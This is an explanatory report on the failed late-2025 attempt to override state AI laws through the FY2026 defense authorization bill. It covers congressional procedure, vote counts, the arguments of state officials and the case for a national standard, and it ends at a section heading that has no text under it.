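# The attempt to override state AI laws through the FY2026 defense bill, and the objections to it

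## What House leaders proposed in November 2025

In November 2025 Republican leaders in the US House of Representatives tried to use the annual defense policy bill to stop states from enforcing their laws on artificial intelligence (AI). Republicans in Congress had failed to do this earlier that year in a tax and spending bill. The second attempt lasted about two weeks. Steve Scalise of Louisiana, the House majority leader, disclosed it on November 17, and President Donald Trump endorsed it the next day. On December 2 Scalise told reporters that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for the measure, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). Nine days later Trump signed an executive order aimed at the same state laws.

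States have passed hundreds of AI-related laws in recent years, on subjects from child safety to algorithmic bias, while Congress has done very little, according to *It's Back. Congress Gears Up for Year-End Fight Over Moratorium* (Lima-Strong, 2025). Supporters of federal action call the result a "patchwork" because a company selling nationwide has to track and obey different AI rules across the 50 states.

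### The state laws at stake

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers of the most capable AI models to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. Colorado's SB 24-205 requires companies that build or use "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care that those systems do not discriminate against consumers. Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, in force since May 2024, requires certain businesses to tell consumers when they are dealing with generative AI, such as a chatbot. Other businesses must tell consumers if they ask.

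The descriptions of the Colorado and Utah laws come from *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*, by Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee. (It gives February 2026 as the start date for the Colorado duties, which Colorado later postponed.) Cantwell opposed both attempts, but her list is still useful for showing how varied the laws are. Tennessee's ELVIS Act protects a person's voice against simulation, several cities ban the use of algorithms to set rents, and Maryland requires its own agencies to assess high-risk AI before they use it. A federal provision broad enough to cover SB 53 could easily cover these laws too, depending on its wording.

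### The defense bill

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is the yearly law that sets US defense policy and authorizes defense spending. Congress appropriates the money in separate bills. The act for fiscal year 2025 ran to 794 pages and authorized $883.7 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025).

That act was the 64th in as many fiscal years. Because of this record, people in Washington call the NDAA a must-pass bill. Nearly everyone expects Congress to enact it whatever else happens, which makes it attractive to members who want to pass unrelated measures. A member who dislikes one of these added provisions, called riders, may have to vote against the whole defense bill to stop it, and few want to do that. The Congressional Research Service notes that the bill frequently carries legislation that belongs to committees other than Armed Services,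 partly because Congress enacts it so consistently.

The Armed Services Committees of the House and Senate each draft a defense bill, each chamber passes its own version, and negotiators drawn mainly from the two committees settle on a single text. If they produce a formal conference report, members can debate it but cannot amend it, according to the Congressional Research Service's other *Defense Primer* (2025), on the bill's procedure. By mid-November 2025 the fiscal 2026 bill had reached the negotiating stage. Neither the House nor the Senate version contained anything overriding state AI laws, according to MacKenzie, in *Last-Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak into the NDAA*, a statement from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that fought the measure. Scalise was therefore proposing to add new material to the bill at its last stage. Lima-Strong reported that leaders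 might instead offer the override as a separate amendment on the floor in December.

### Preemption and moratorium

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law on the same matter. It rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, under which valid federal law prevails over conflicting state law. In policy debates, the word often implies that federal rules will replace the state ones. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, described it as Congress overriding state laws with national standards.

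In this dispute, a moratorium is a ban for a fixed period on states enforcing their AI laws, whether or not a federal rule replaces them. Lawyers would count it as a form of preemption. Frazier and Thierer (2025), who support the idea, classed the ban in the 2025 tax bill as "express preemption" in their guide *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, because its wording forbade enforcement outright. They also pointed to precedents for blocking state rules without writing federal ones to replace them, such as the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which blocked certain state taxes on internet commerce.

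The two words overlap in meaning, and in November 2025 reporters used both for the same proposal, but the political difference was large. Punchbowl News reported at the time that some moderate Democrats and several conservative Republicans were open to a federal AI law that would override state ones, but did not want a blanket pause on state regulation before a federal standard existed.

### The first attempt, May to July 2025

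The tax and spending bill, which its backers named the One Big Beautiful Bill, moved through a procedure called budget reconciliation. The procedure was attractive because a reconciliation bill can pass the Senate with a simple majority, while most bills need 60 of 100 votes. But under the Byrd rule, senators can strike out provisions that have no real bearing on the budget.

The House passed the bill 215 to 214 on May 22, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. It included a ten-year ban on states and localities enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, as quoted by the law firm Proskauer. States could still enforce criminal laws, laws that made AI easier to deploy, and general laws that treated AI like any comparable technology.

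In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, replaced the flat ban with a funding condition. His text, which Roll Call (2025) described on June 6, offered $500 million for AI infrastructure through the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which gives states federal grants to build internet networks. To qualify, a state had to pause its AI laws. The spending strengthened the case for including the measure in a budget bill, and the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the Byrd rule, approved a version. By then the drafters were calling the moratorium a "temporary pause," Axios (2025) reported.

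Accounts differed on how much money a state stood to lose. Democratic staff of the Senate Commerce Committee read the late-June text as freezing the whole $42.45 billion BEAD program until states certified that they had complied, and gave the example of Utah, which had AI laws and a $317 million BEAD allocation. On July 1, Insurance Journal (2025) described the Senate version as restricting access only to the new $500 million. Cruz and Cantwell still disagreed about this during the final night of voting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding*.

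By that night, Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had opposed the moratorium, had agreed with Cruz on a compromise that cut it to five years and widened the exceptions. Their text, printed in the Congressional Record (2025), would have let states keep enforcing general laws on matters such as child online safety and the protection of a person's name, image, voice or likeness, provided those laws addressed AI "without undue or disproportionate burden." Both sides in the broadband argument could cite parts of it. It would have withheld only the new $500 million from states that refused the pause. But it would also have let the Commerce Department take back "grant funds" from a state that had accepted some of the new money and then broken the pause, and nothing in that clause limited the penalty to the new money.

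Blackburn abandoned the deal less than a day after striking it, according to Andrews in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*. On the floor, Blackburn argued that Congress had repeatedly failed to legislate on emerging technology but the states had done so. Cruz complained that "outside interests" had sunk an agreement that would have passed easily, and he withdrew the five-year text. He suggested that the Senate approve Blackburn's amendment to remove the provision by voice vote, which would not record individual votes, but Blackburn asked for a roll call.

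Early on July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment that Blackburn offered with Cantwell, whose full text was "Strike section 40012." Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote against it. The Congressional Record lists the vote under June 30 because the Senate was still in the session it had opened that morning.

In that vote, senators removed the entire section, which still carried the ten-year term. They never voted on the five-year version. The 99 included Cruz, who had written the provision. By then no sponsor was left to defend it, so the tally is a poor measure of how many senators opposed overriding state AI laws in principle. There was still plenty of opposition. In *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, the Senate Commerce Committee's Democrats counted 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general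 against the provision. Trump signed the bill without the provision on July 4.

### The second attempt, November 17 to 30, 2025

On Monday, November 17, reporters from Punchbowl News asked Scalise about technology policy in the NDAA. "We're still looking at trying to do that," he said, adding that "we obviously tried on preemption" in the tax bill. Tech Oversight Project's *ALERT* (2025), a press release from an advocacy group that opposes preemption, quotes the article. Punchbowl's reporters thought the plan would be "a really big lift" because it needed votes from some of the members who had forced the provision out of the tax bill that summer. Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, called it "a poison pill" that evening and promised to block it.

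Trump endorsed the effort on the evening of November 18 in a Truth Social post, quoted at length in Quinlan (2025), *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. He asked for "one Federal Standard" in place of 50 state regimes, warned that China would otherwise catch up, and told Congress to "Put it in the NDAA, or pass a separate Bill." In the summer he had made no direct public statement on the moratorium, as IAPP's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam* pointed out, and senators had only Cruz's account of his views. His wording matters because a single federal standard differs from a moratorium, and nobody had published such a standard.

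The main accounts of who was behind the drafting rely on unnamed sources. On November 20, Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025) named Scalise and David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, as leaders of the drive, with technology lobbyists also pressing for it. It said the aim was to preempt "some" state laws and head off regulation in New York and California. *Congress Could Slip a Major AI Regulation Change Into the NDAA* (Adams, 2025), citing Axios, also named Cruz and reported that he and Scalise had been showing language around the Capitol. According to Insurance Journal (2025), Meta, OpenAI, Google and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had all argued for a federal standard that would override state rules. This is good evidence of what the companies wanted, but weaker evidence that any of them asked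 for it to go in the defense bill.

Also on November 20, two Republican aides told Axios that House leaders were pressing ahead with the proposal. A leaked draft executive order on the same subject looked likely to be delayed, which put more pressure on Congress to act, according to Axios' *Republicans ready new proposal to block state AI laws* (2025). The same day, Senators Ed Markey and Elizabeth Warren urged fellow Democrats to oppose any NDAA that included the provision. The California Attorney General (2025) wrote to congressional leaders on November 21 opposing the "reported efforts," and on November 26 a group of House members sent their own letter, which Representative Matsui's office (2025) released.

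Congressional leaders had hoped to settle the defense bill before Thanksgiving, November 27, but they had not resolved the AI question by then. The White House and its allies kept pushing for the override during the holiday recess, and House leaders were acting at Trump's request, according to Everett's *Fight over state-level AI rules heats up in Congress* (2025).

### What was known of the text

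Nobody published the text of the proposal. In November, MacKenzie complained that Scalise had released neither the text nor an overview of the measure's scope or length. On December 2, Adams, writing for a conservative outlet, still described the precise language as unknown.

The remaining evidence comes from people who had seen or heard of drafts, and their accounts differ. Axios reported a "flurry of proposals," all in flux, ranging from language copying California's new AI law, SB 53, to a limited form of preemption. TechCrunch's *The race to regulate AI sparks shutdown* cites a source who said negotiators were narrowing the measure and might spare state laws on children's safety and transparency. Copying SB 53 would have replaced the state law with a federal version, while sparing transparency laws might have left it in place, since it is largely a transparency law. House leaders had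 probably not settled on a single proposal.

| Version | Length | Effect on states | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax bill as the House passed it, May 2025 | Ten years | No enforcement of AI laws, with exceptions | Senate Republicans rewrote it |
| Senate section 40012, late June 2025 | Ten years | Pause on AI laws as a condition of broadband money; amount in dispute | Senate removed it, 99–1 |
| Blackburn–Cruz amendment, June 30, 2025 | Five years | Pause as a condition of a share of $500 million, with wider exceptions | Cruz withdrew it before a vote |
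| Defense bill drafts, November 2025 | Unknown | Unknown; conflicting reports | In neither chamber's passed bill |

Press accounts that give the November measure a definite length therefore need checking against the summer's texts. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* (Belanger, 2025), for instance, described a measure that would stop states "from passing AI laws for a decade." The ten-year term comes from the tax bill, and the House-passed version of that ban covered only the enforcement of AI laws, so states could still pass them. Opponents in Congress similarly equated the new provision with an earlier one. The November 20 letter to Democrats, which Senator Markey's office (2025) released, treated it as the provision the Senate had defeated 99 to 1, though the signers had no public text to compare.

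## Objections to using the defense bill, and why the provision was dropped

Members of Congress had no text to examine, so they spent much of November arguing about whether party leaders should add a measure like this to the defense bill at all, and whether they should do it so late. The answer depends partly on how unrelated provisions normally get into the bill.

### How a rider gets into the final bill

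The House passed its version of the fiscal 2026 bill by 231 to 196 on September 10, and the Senate passed its own by 77 to 20 on October 9, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA* (2026). Both chambers then had to approve identical text. The leaders of the two Armed Services Committees negotiated it without the traditional conference committee, which Congress had also skipped for three of the previous four defense bills. The Republican chairs were Mike Rogers of Alabama in the House and Roger Wicker of Mississippi in the Senate. The senior Democrats were Adam Smith of Washington and Jack Reed of Rhode Island.

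Subjects such as housing and AI belong to other committees, known as the committees of jurisdiction. The Washington Examiner's *AI regulation ban eludes White House despite defense bill push* quotes Rogers as saying that Congress has historically added outside measures "when the four corners of the committees of jurisdiction agree to it." The four corners are the chair and the senior minority member of the responsible committee in each chamber. Two of the four come from the minority party, and under this custom any of the four can keep a rider out. The custom binds the negotiators only as far as they choose to honor it.

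A less strict requirement applies earlier in the year, when the House Armed Services Committee amends and votes on its own draft. A member whose amendment touches another committee's field typically needs a letter from that committee's chair waiving the right to review it. The Congressional Research Service does not describe a need for a letter from the senior minority member as well. The chair of the relevant House committee for AI supported a moratorium and would probably have signed. But the Armed Services Committee took up its bill on July 15, two weeks after the Senate had voted to remove the moratorium from the tax bill, and neither chamber's version included the override. The override's backers tried again in November, when the stricter requirement applied.

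The House approved the negotiators' agreement as a single text, which included a 3.8% pay raise for service members. The Senate then passed it unchanged.

### Who had to agree on AI

The House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Senate Commerce, Science, and Transportation Committee had jurisdiction. Their chairs, Brett Guthrie of Kentucky and Ted Cruz, were pushing for a federal moratorium, according to The Center Square's *Debate over AI heats up as GOP scraps moratorium in annual Defense bill*.

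Two senior Democrats objected to the plan. On November 18, the day after Scalise disclosed it, Frank Pallone of New Jersey argued at a hearing on chatbots that Congress should not block state rules on AI's harms before passing comparable rules of its own (*Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery*, 2025). Maria Cantwell had led the summer's fight against the moratorium. She was also the lead Democratic negotiator in both of the 2025 attempts and dealt with Scalise, according to *AI & Tech Brief* (2026), a newsletter that Representative Ted Lieu's office reposted. She did not oppose federal rules as such, and in December she called for "a bipartisan national AI framework" (Senate Commerce Committee, *Ranking Member Cantwell Statement on Trump AI Executive Order*, 2025).

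That left two of the four corners in favor and two against. In the week Trump endorsed the measure, Rogers told Politico he understood that the four had not agreed, "which means I'm gonna have a problem with it." He objected to the procedure and did not criticize the policy. Reed criticized the policy itself, calling the measure a giveaway to Big Tech that inappropriately diminished states' rights, the Washington Examiner reported.

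Other members of the two Armed Services Committees were lukewarm. On November 20 Wicker said he hadn't "been focusing on" the issue, according to Government Technology's *White House Continues Push for AI Regulations Ban*. Representative Rob Wittman, a Virginia Republican, sympathized with companies facing a patchwork of state rules but did not want to remove them without "a really thoughtful framework" as a replacement. He expected the measure to be "out" of the bill. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, thought Congress could borrow some of the states' ideas for a national policy.

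### Four objections to the process

House Democrats objected in three letters. About 80 members signed a November 26 letter, led by Doris Matsui of California, to the party leaders of both chambers. Yvette Clarke of New York and 43 colleagues wrote to the Armed Services leaders. Deborah Ross of North Carolina and eight others wrote to Speaker Mike Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader. Ross's letter and the press release announcing Clarke's are both dated December 3, a day after Scalise gave up on using the defense bill, so these two letters show what members thought but are weaker evidence of why he changed course.

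Matsui's group relied heavily on the Senate's 99–1 vote in July. According to the text Rep. Matsui's office released, the signers wrote that the Senate had already rejected "this same AI moratorium concept" and that party leaders were now trying to "quietly jam through" the idea. The vote was less than five months old, and many of the same people were behind both attempts. But Congress often returns to measures that have failed, and how much the July vote should count depends on how closely the November drafts resembled the section that senators struck. Bloomberg Government reported that some of the proposals in circulation would have replaced state efforts with a narrow set of federal standards. The July section contained no such standards.

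The complaint about skipping committees was stronger. In the usual process, which members call "regular order," the responsible committee holds hearings, considers amendments and votes before the full chamber does. Ross's group asked in its letter for AI legislation to follow that process (Office of Rep. Ross, 2025). Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained that Republicans were holding hearings on the risks of chatbots while undercutting state legislatures "behind closed doors," as quoted by Common Dreams, a progressive news site. In a committee session, the sponsors would have had to explain which state laws the measure reached, and opponents could have tried to narrow it. The defense bill's own process is partly closed, since the Senate committee considers its version in closed session. But the Senate and House versions had each gone through a committee vote (26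 to 1 and 55 to 2) and consideration of amendments on the floor, while the AI language had gone through neither.

Another problem was that members could not read the measure. Clarke's group had no specific wording to oppose, so it had to ask for the exclusion of "any AI moratorium or preemption" (Office of Rep. Yvette Clarke, 2025). Supporters could fairly answer that negotiators rarely publish their drafts and that the text would have been public before any vote. But members would have had little time to study it. The final bill ran to more than 3,000 pages, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, and the House voted on it three days after its release. Anyone could have found an AI section in that time, but it would have been harder to work out its effects. On the last night of the summer debate, senators still disagreed about how much broadband money their own version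 put at risk.

Ross and her colleagues also thought the measure did not belong in a defense bill, calling it "inconsistent with the purpose and goals of the NDAA" and the bill an "unrelated legislative vehicle." This is a reasonable argument about how Congress ought to work, but it is hard to defend as a description of how Congress treats the defense bill.

### Other riders, and whether Rogers's rule held

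In the same weeks, negotiators were also working on a package to increase housing supply and on repealing sanctions on Syria. The enacted law includes the Lumbee Fairness Act, which concerns a Native American tribe in North Carolina, a Coast Guard authorization, and the North Pacific Research Board Enhancement Act, according to the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*. It also requires the FBI to notify Congress when candidates for federal office are under investigation. An AI measure would not have been unusual among these measures, and its supporters had a national security argument, about competition with China, that several of the others lacked.

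Defense bills customarily carry riders, so the complaint about relevance was not enough to rule out the AI measure. But the custom does not show that the measure met Rogers's condition for adding riders, and the other riders suggest that this condition was applied in practice.

Housing is the most useful comparison. Three of the four corners had agreed to put significant parts of the package in the bill: Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren and Representative Maxine Waters. The White House supported it too. French Hill of Arkansas, the Republican chair of the House Financial Services Committee, wanted his committee to have its own say, and the negotiators left the package out, as National Mortgage News' *Housing falls out of must-pass defense spending package* reported. One refusal was enough to outweigh the White House and three corners. The AI measure had the White House and two. (Housing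 legislation with Hill among its sponsors became law separately on July 11, 2026, according to LegiScan's *21st Century ROAD to Housing Act* (2026).)

By contrast, negotiators resolved the Syria dispute once Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, dropped his objection to the repeal.

New limits on US investment in China are a harder case, because they went into the final bill even though some Republicans on Hill's committee had reservations about them. A government shutdown also prevented the committee from holding a hearing it had hoped for, so members had no chance to offer amendments, according to the Washington Examiner's *IVF, China, and housing*. The limits look like an exception both to Rogers's rule and to the idea that a rider needs a full committee record. But the members' reservations don't show that Hill, the chair, refused, and he may have agreed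 in the end. The Senate had also added the limits to its version of the bill in October, which gave them a standing that the AI language never had.

Party leaders could also keep provisions out of the bill. Johnson opposed an expansion of fertility treatment for service members, and the final text omitted it. Leaders' support was less reliable for getting provisions in. House leaders had promised a group of right-wing Republicans that the bill would ban the Federal Reserve from creating a digital currency, but the final text omitted that ban too. The AI measure's main advantage in Congress was also the backing of House leaders.

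### The votes in the Senate

Ending debate in the Senate usually takes 60 votes. Republicans held 53 seats and Democrats 47, according to the Texas Tribune (2025). The AI measure would therefore have needed at least seven Democratic votes, plus one more for each Republican who did not support it.

Some Republicans were likely to oppose the provision. Josh Hawley of Missouri, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin had joined forces against the summer's version, Fox News reported. If no other Republicans had opposed it, the measure would have needed ten Democrats. When the November attempt failed, Hawley wrote that it was "a terrible provision and should remain OUT," according to a Center Square article in Beecher Local (2025). The three had different views on federal regulation. Hawley agreed that Congress should create a single standard and proposed starting with a ban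 on chatbots for minors. Blackburn wanted federal rules that protected children, consumers, creators and conservatives. Johnson doubted that Congress would write a good framework.

This count applies to a vote on the AI measure alone, such as a vote on a floor amendment. If the measure had been in the negotiated text, senators would have had to accept or reject it along with the rest of the defense bill, which was the appeal of using that bill. The final version passed the Senate with 77 votes. If the same 77 senators had been ready to end debate on a version with the AI measure, opponents would have had to win over 18 of them to block it. At least 24 of the 77 came from the Democratic side, since there were only 53 Republicans. Democrats could therefore have stopped the bill without Republican help, but only if a large share of those who normally supported it had been willing to hold it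 up.

Markey and Warren (2025) asked Senate Democrats to "stand united" against the provision in their letter of November 20. Brian Schatz, who had called it "a poison pill" (one that would make the whole bill fail), later left room for a deal. He said a federal standard that overrode state laws "would be one thing," but this measure would keep the states from acting while Congress worked out what to do.

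Nobody published a count of how many Democrats would have followed through, and such threats are easy to make before there is a text. Republican leaders still had reason to take them seriously, because even a defense bill can stall for lack of 60 votes. In July 2026, an attempt to open debate on the next year's bill failed in the Senate, 50 to 46, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026).

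The measure was easier to pass in the House, where a simple majority is enough. Opposition came mainly from Democrats. The Congressional Progressive Caucus, which represents the party's left wing, officially opposed the rider after a supermajority of its members voted to do so. Some Republicans objected too. Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia insisted that states must keep the right to make their own AI laws and that "Federalism must be preserved," as quoted in The Washington Stand, a conservative outlet.

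### The withdrawal and the final bill

On December 1, three days before the defense bill's planned release, House Democratic leader Jeffries said the AI proposal "hasn't been brought to the leadership level yet" (S&P Global, 2025). If that was accurate, House Republican leaders had not yet tried to settle the matter with him, although Cantwell and Scalise had been in contact.

The next day John Thune of South Dakota, the Senate majority leader, said the White House was still looking for a version "that works but preserves states' rights," but that "both sides are kind of dug in." By then Rogers, too, thought the measure would stay out of the bill. He told Politico, as quoted by Adams, that it had "lost its momentum" and lacked support.

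Scalise conceded that same day, December 2, that the defense bill was not the best place for the measure, though he told reporters that adding it would have been "great." He said Republicans were "still looking at other places because there's still an interest," according to Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025).

Disputes over other riders delayed the bill, and the text came out on the evening of Sunday, December 7, according to the Washington Examiner's *NDAA text neglects IVF expansion and housing but includes China restrictions* (2025). The Congressional Research Service dates the release to December 8. The text contained no override of state AI laws, but it directed the defense secretary to develop a Pentagon-wide policy for the secure use of AI. The House passed the bill by 312 to 112 on December 10, and the Senate passed it by 77 to 20 on December 17. Trump, who had turned to an executive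 order by then, signed the bill on December 18, according to the White House's *CONGRESSIONAL BILL S. 1071 SIGNED INTO LAW* (2025).

### Why it failed

Of the explanations for why the provision was dropped, the committee veto has the best direct evidence. More than a week before Scalise withdrew the AI measure, Rogers stated the rule and said the measure did not meet it. In the same negotiation, the housing package was dropped over a single objection. Rogers was also one of the few people with a direct say over the text. His December remark that the measure "doesn't have enough support" was less specific, since it could refer to the four corners, to votes on the floor, or to both.

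The provision may also have been dropped because it lacked the votes in the Senate. Republicans needed Democratic votes, and the Senate Democrats who spoke publicly about the provision opposed it. This was a serious obstacle, but the provision never came to a vote, so it is not known whether senators would have blocked a defense bill over it.

Division among Republicans made the provision harder to pass, but it was probably not decisive by itself. A united party would still have had only 53 votes in the Senate, and Pallone and Cantwell would still have been two of the four corners. Unity might have made Rogers more willing to set the custom aside, but there is no evidence either way.

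The record does not show whether the committee veto or a lack of Senate votes stopped the provision, because the two were linked. Cantwell was one of the four committee leaders whose agreement was needed, and she was also one of the Democratic votes in the Senate. Some of her colleagues would probably have followed her if she had accepted a draft. She would also have had less reason to hold out if Scalise had already found seven or more Senate Democrats. Scalise's December 2 statement fits either explanation.

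Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* traced the failure further back, to the decision to seek preemption without a meaningful federal standard. It argued that this decision united child-safety groups, Trump allies such as Steve Bannon, and the left. The comments of Wittman, Schatz and Pallone fit this account, since each objected to removing state rules without an adequate replacement. But the account may oversimplify the drafts, some of which included narrow federal standards. A draft with more substantial rules might have won over Cantwell or Schatz, but House leaders never published one, so we can't know how many Republicans' support it would have lost.

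## Objections from state authority and national security

Many state officials agreed with the members of Congress who objected to removing state rules without an adequate replacement. They also argued that states see AI's harms sooner than Congress does and can correct their laws faster. This objection would apply even if Congress passed some rules of its own.

### Letters from state officials and advocacy groups

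On November 25 a group of attorneys general, the chief legal officers of their states, asked congressional leaders to reject a moratorium. The National Association of Attorneys General, which sent the letter for them, counted 36 "state attorneys general." Four of the 36 serve the District of Columbia, American Samoa, the Northern Mariana Islands and the US Virgin Islands, so the letter had the backing of 32 states. Riley (2025), in *AGs Urge Congress To Reject Trump's Ban On State AI Laws*, also counted 32. (The association's press release lists Nevada, while the summary that the National Association of Attorneys General (2025) posted with the letter lists Nebraska instead.)

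Louisiana's attorney general signed, although Scalise, who represents the state, was leading the effort in the House. Louisiana's governor, Jeff Landry, had already signed the June letter against the summer's moratorium, in which a group of Republican governors asked Congress to let states work as "laboratories of democracy" (Ivey, Dunleavy and colleagues, 2025). Colorado's attorney general is not on the November list, nor are those of Florida and Arkansas, whose governors were among the loudest Republican critics of the plan.

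The attorneys general pointed to laws that states had passed on AI-generated explicit images, deception of voters, rent-setting algorithms and spam calls. They noted that 20 states had comprehensive privacy laws, most of which let consumers opt out of high-risk automated decisions. A ban that covered "automated decision systems," like the one in the tax bill, could have applied to those privacy laws too. The attorneys general did not oppose federal regulation, but they asked Congress to develop it with the states.

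A day earlier, some 280 state lawmakers from 43 states had sent their own letter. MacKenzie's press release, *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA*, put the total at more than 290, but its party breakdown (176 Democrats, 103 Republicans and one independent) adds up to 280. The lawmakers argued that states and localities might find it easier than Washington to keep up with AI "in real time," as quoted in The Washington Stand's *AI Regulation Moratorium Fails to Pass Senate NDAA* (2025). The record supports them on the narrow point of who acts first, since well over half the states enacted AI measures in 2025, according to National Conference of State Legislatures figures cited by the Washington Examiner.

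Opponents disagreed about how much room to leave for a federal law. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, wanted any federal AI law to be "a floor, not a ceiling" (California Attorney General, 2025). Under this approach, called floor preemption, a federal law overrides weaker state laws but leaves stronger ones in place. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, likewise asked Congress not to override "stronger" state laws in any bill. The leaders of the National Conference of State Legislatures, a Democrat from Illinois and a Republican from Montana, opposed "any effort to override" state AI laws, S&P Global (2025) reported. In its *Statement on Republican Efforts to Block State AI Laws* (2025), the center-left think tank Third Way agreed with Trump that the country needed one federal standard for AI development, but it faulted the Republican proposals and wanted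 a federal safety framework.

Floor preemption would not satisfy companies that want uniform rules, because states could still add different requirements above the federal minimum.

The advocacy groups put more weight on the risk that no government would oversee AI. On November 19, more than 200 organizations, including Common Sense Media, the Brennan Center for Justice and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, signed Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025), a letter warning that even a company that deliberately designed a harmful algorithm would be "unaccountable to lawmakers and the public." That would have overstated the effect of the summer's House ban, which left criminal laws and many general laws in force. Nobody outside the negotiations knew whether the November drafts went further. The groups had a better argument about evidence. A regulator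 trying to prove discrimination under a general civil rights law may need to see how an AI system reached its decisions. If Congress blocked the state laws that require companies to disclose this, the civil rights law would still apply but would be hard to enforce.

### The Republican governors

Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, called the plan "a subsidy to Big Tech" on November 18. According to Quinlan, he said it would prevent states from protecting against harms including apps that prey on children, online censorship of political speech, and data centers' demands on power and water. He also objected to the method, writing that "sneaking it into the defense bill is an insult to voters" (quoted in Nusca, 2025, *Top Republicans reject Trump proposal to ban state AI regulation*).

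DeSantis had a planned "AI Bill of Rights" for Florida to protect, but he also objected to Congress blocking the states without a "coherent regulatory scheme" at the federal level, according to Axios' *States defiant in face of Trump's AI executive order* (2025). He made the same argument in June 2026, calling preemption without a framework an "amnesty for Big Tech," according to the Washington Examiner's *DeSantis lambastes White House over possibility of blocking state-level AI laws* (2026).

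Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas had made a similar case during the summer fight. Her Washington Post op-ed, *America Can't Wait 10 Years to Regulate AI*, supported Trump's tax bill but not the moratorium inside it. She pointed to Congress's slow response to the harms of social media and predicted that industry lobbying would paralyze Congress again. Meanwhile, she wrote, states "would be unable to ban AI child pornography for a full decade," as quoted in The Daily Signal. The House-passed ban exempted criminal laws, so a state could have kept a criminal prohibition, but her point about Congress's pace does not depend on that example.

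In November Sanders told Republicans to "drop the preemption plan now." Her office was much softer when Adams asked about the revived ban for an article published December 2. It said she supported Trump's leadership on AI and looked forward to working with his administration to "win the race against China and also protect Americans," but did not mention state authority. She may not have changed her mind, but the White House could reasonably have expected less public resistance from her after that.

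### The case for one national rule

Supporters had a serious answer to these objections. Thierer (2025), a senior fellow at the free-market think tank R Street Institute, presented it to a House Judiciary subcommittee in September, two months before Scalise disclosed the plan.

Companies build AI systems for a national market, and the systems tend to become more useful as more people use them. When states write different rules, a company may have to change its product or sell it in fewer states. Definitions vary too. Thierer warned of dozens for terms such as "high risk" AI and "consequential decision," so the same product could create a duty for a company in one state and none in the next. Much of the legal work costs about the same whatever the company's size, so it takes a larger share of a startup's budget than of Google's.

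Thierer also objected to the power of the largest states. By his count, more than 1,000 AI-related bills were pending around the country, including almost 50 in California and over 130 in New York. A company that needs those markets may follow their rules everywhere. When that happens, voters in Texas or Ohio live under rules made by legislators they did not elect, and their states can no longer serve as laboratories for a lighter approach.

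These two complaints assume different behavior by companies. Companies that adopt California's rules nationwide have one standard to follow, and the objection is that California chose it, while companies that tailor their products to each state face the cost of the variation. Which complaint applies can depend on the law. To comply with California's SB 53, a developer is likely to write one safety plan for a model it sells everywhere. An employer using AI to screen job applicants can more easily follow different rules in different states. The small-firm argument also fits laws like Colorado's, which covers businesses that merely use AI, better than it fits SB 53, which is aimed at large developers.

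Several Democratic governors shared the worry about differing state rules. Thierer quoted Jared Polis of Colorado, Ned Lamont of Connecticut and Kathy Hochul of New York, who said in September that such rules were not "a model for inspiring innovation." Polis had signed Colorado's AI law in May 2024 while warning that it would create "a complex compliance regime," and later endorsed the idea of a federal moratorium. In August 2025 Colorado's legislature voted to delay the law.

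Thierer treated Colorado as a warning about what states will pass. Colorado also somewhat supports the opposing claim that states can correct their mistakes, since the legislature postponed the law before it took effect. But the postponement was only a partial correction, and in the meantime companies had to prepare for a law whose final form they could not predict.

The best-known cost figure from this period comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, which estimated that a ten-year pause on state AI rules would save the federal government $600 billion between 2026 and 2035. The estimate covers federal savings, not what companies would spend. S&P Global reported that it combined lower prices for what the government buys with higher tax revenue from an AI-driven productivity boom. The revenue part depends on assumptions about how large the boom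 would be and how much of it state laws would prevent, which is the point in dispute. The figure therefore cannot settle whether state laws are costly, and it is little help in judging the burden on a small firm.

Thierer's precedents are more useful. Congress has overridden state rules on airline prices and routes, railroad safety and medical devices. The medical device law, as Thierer quoted it, bars state requirements that differ from or add to the federal ones, so a federal rule applies in place of the state rule. His preferred AI law would also provide a federal replacement. It would displace state regulation of the most advanced models and give their oversight to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, with more authority and money if needed. States could still punish harmful uses of AI under their general laws. He also said Congress could retry the moratorium, but most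 of his precedents and arguments support a federal standard better than a moratorium.

### Whether Congress had the power

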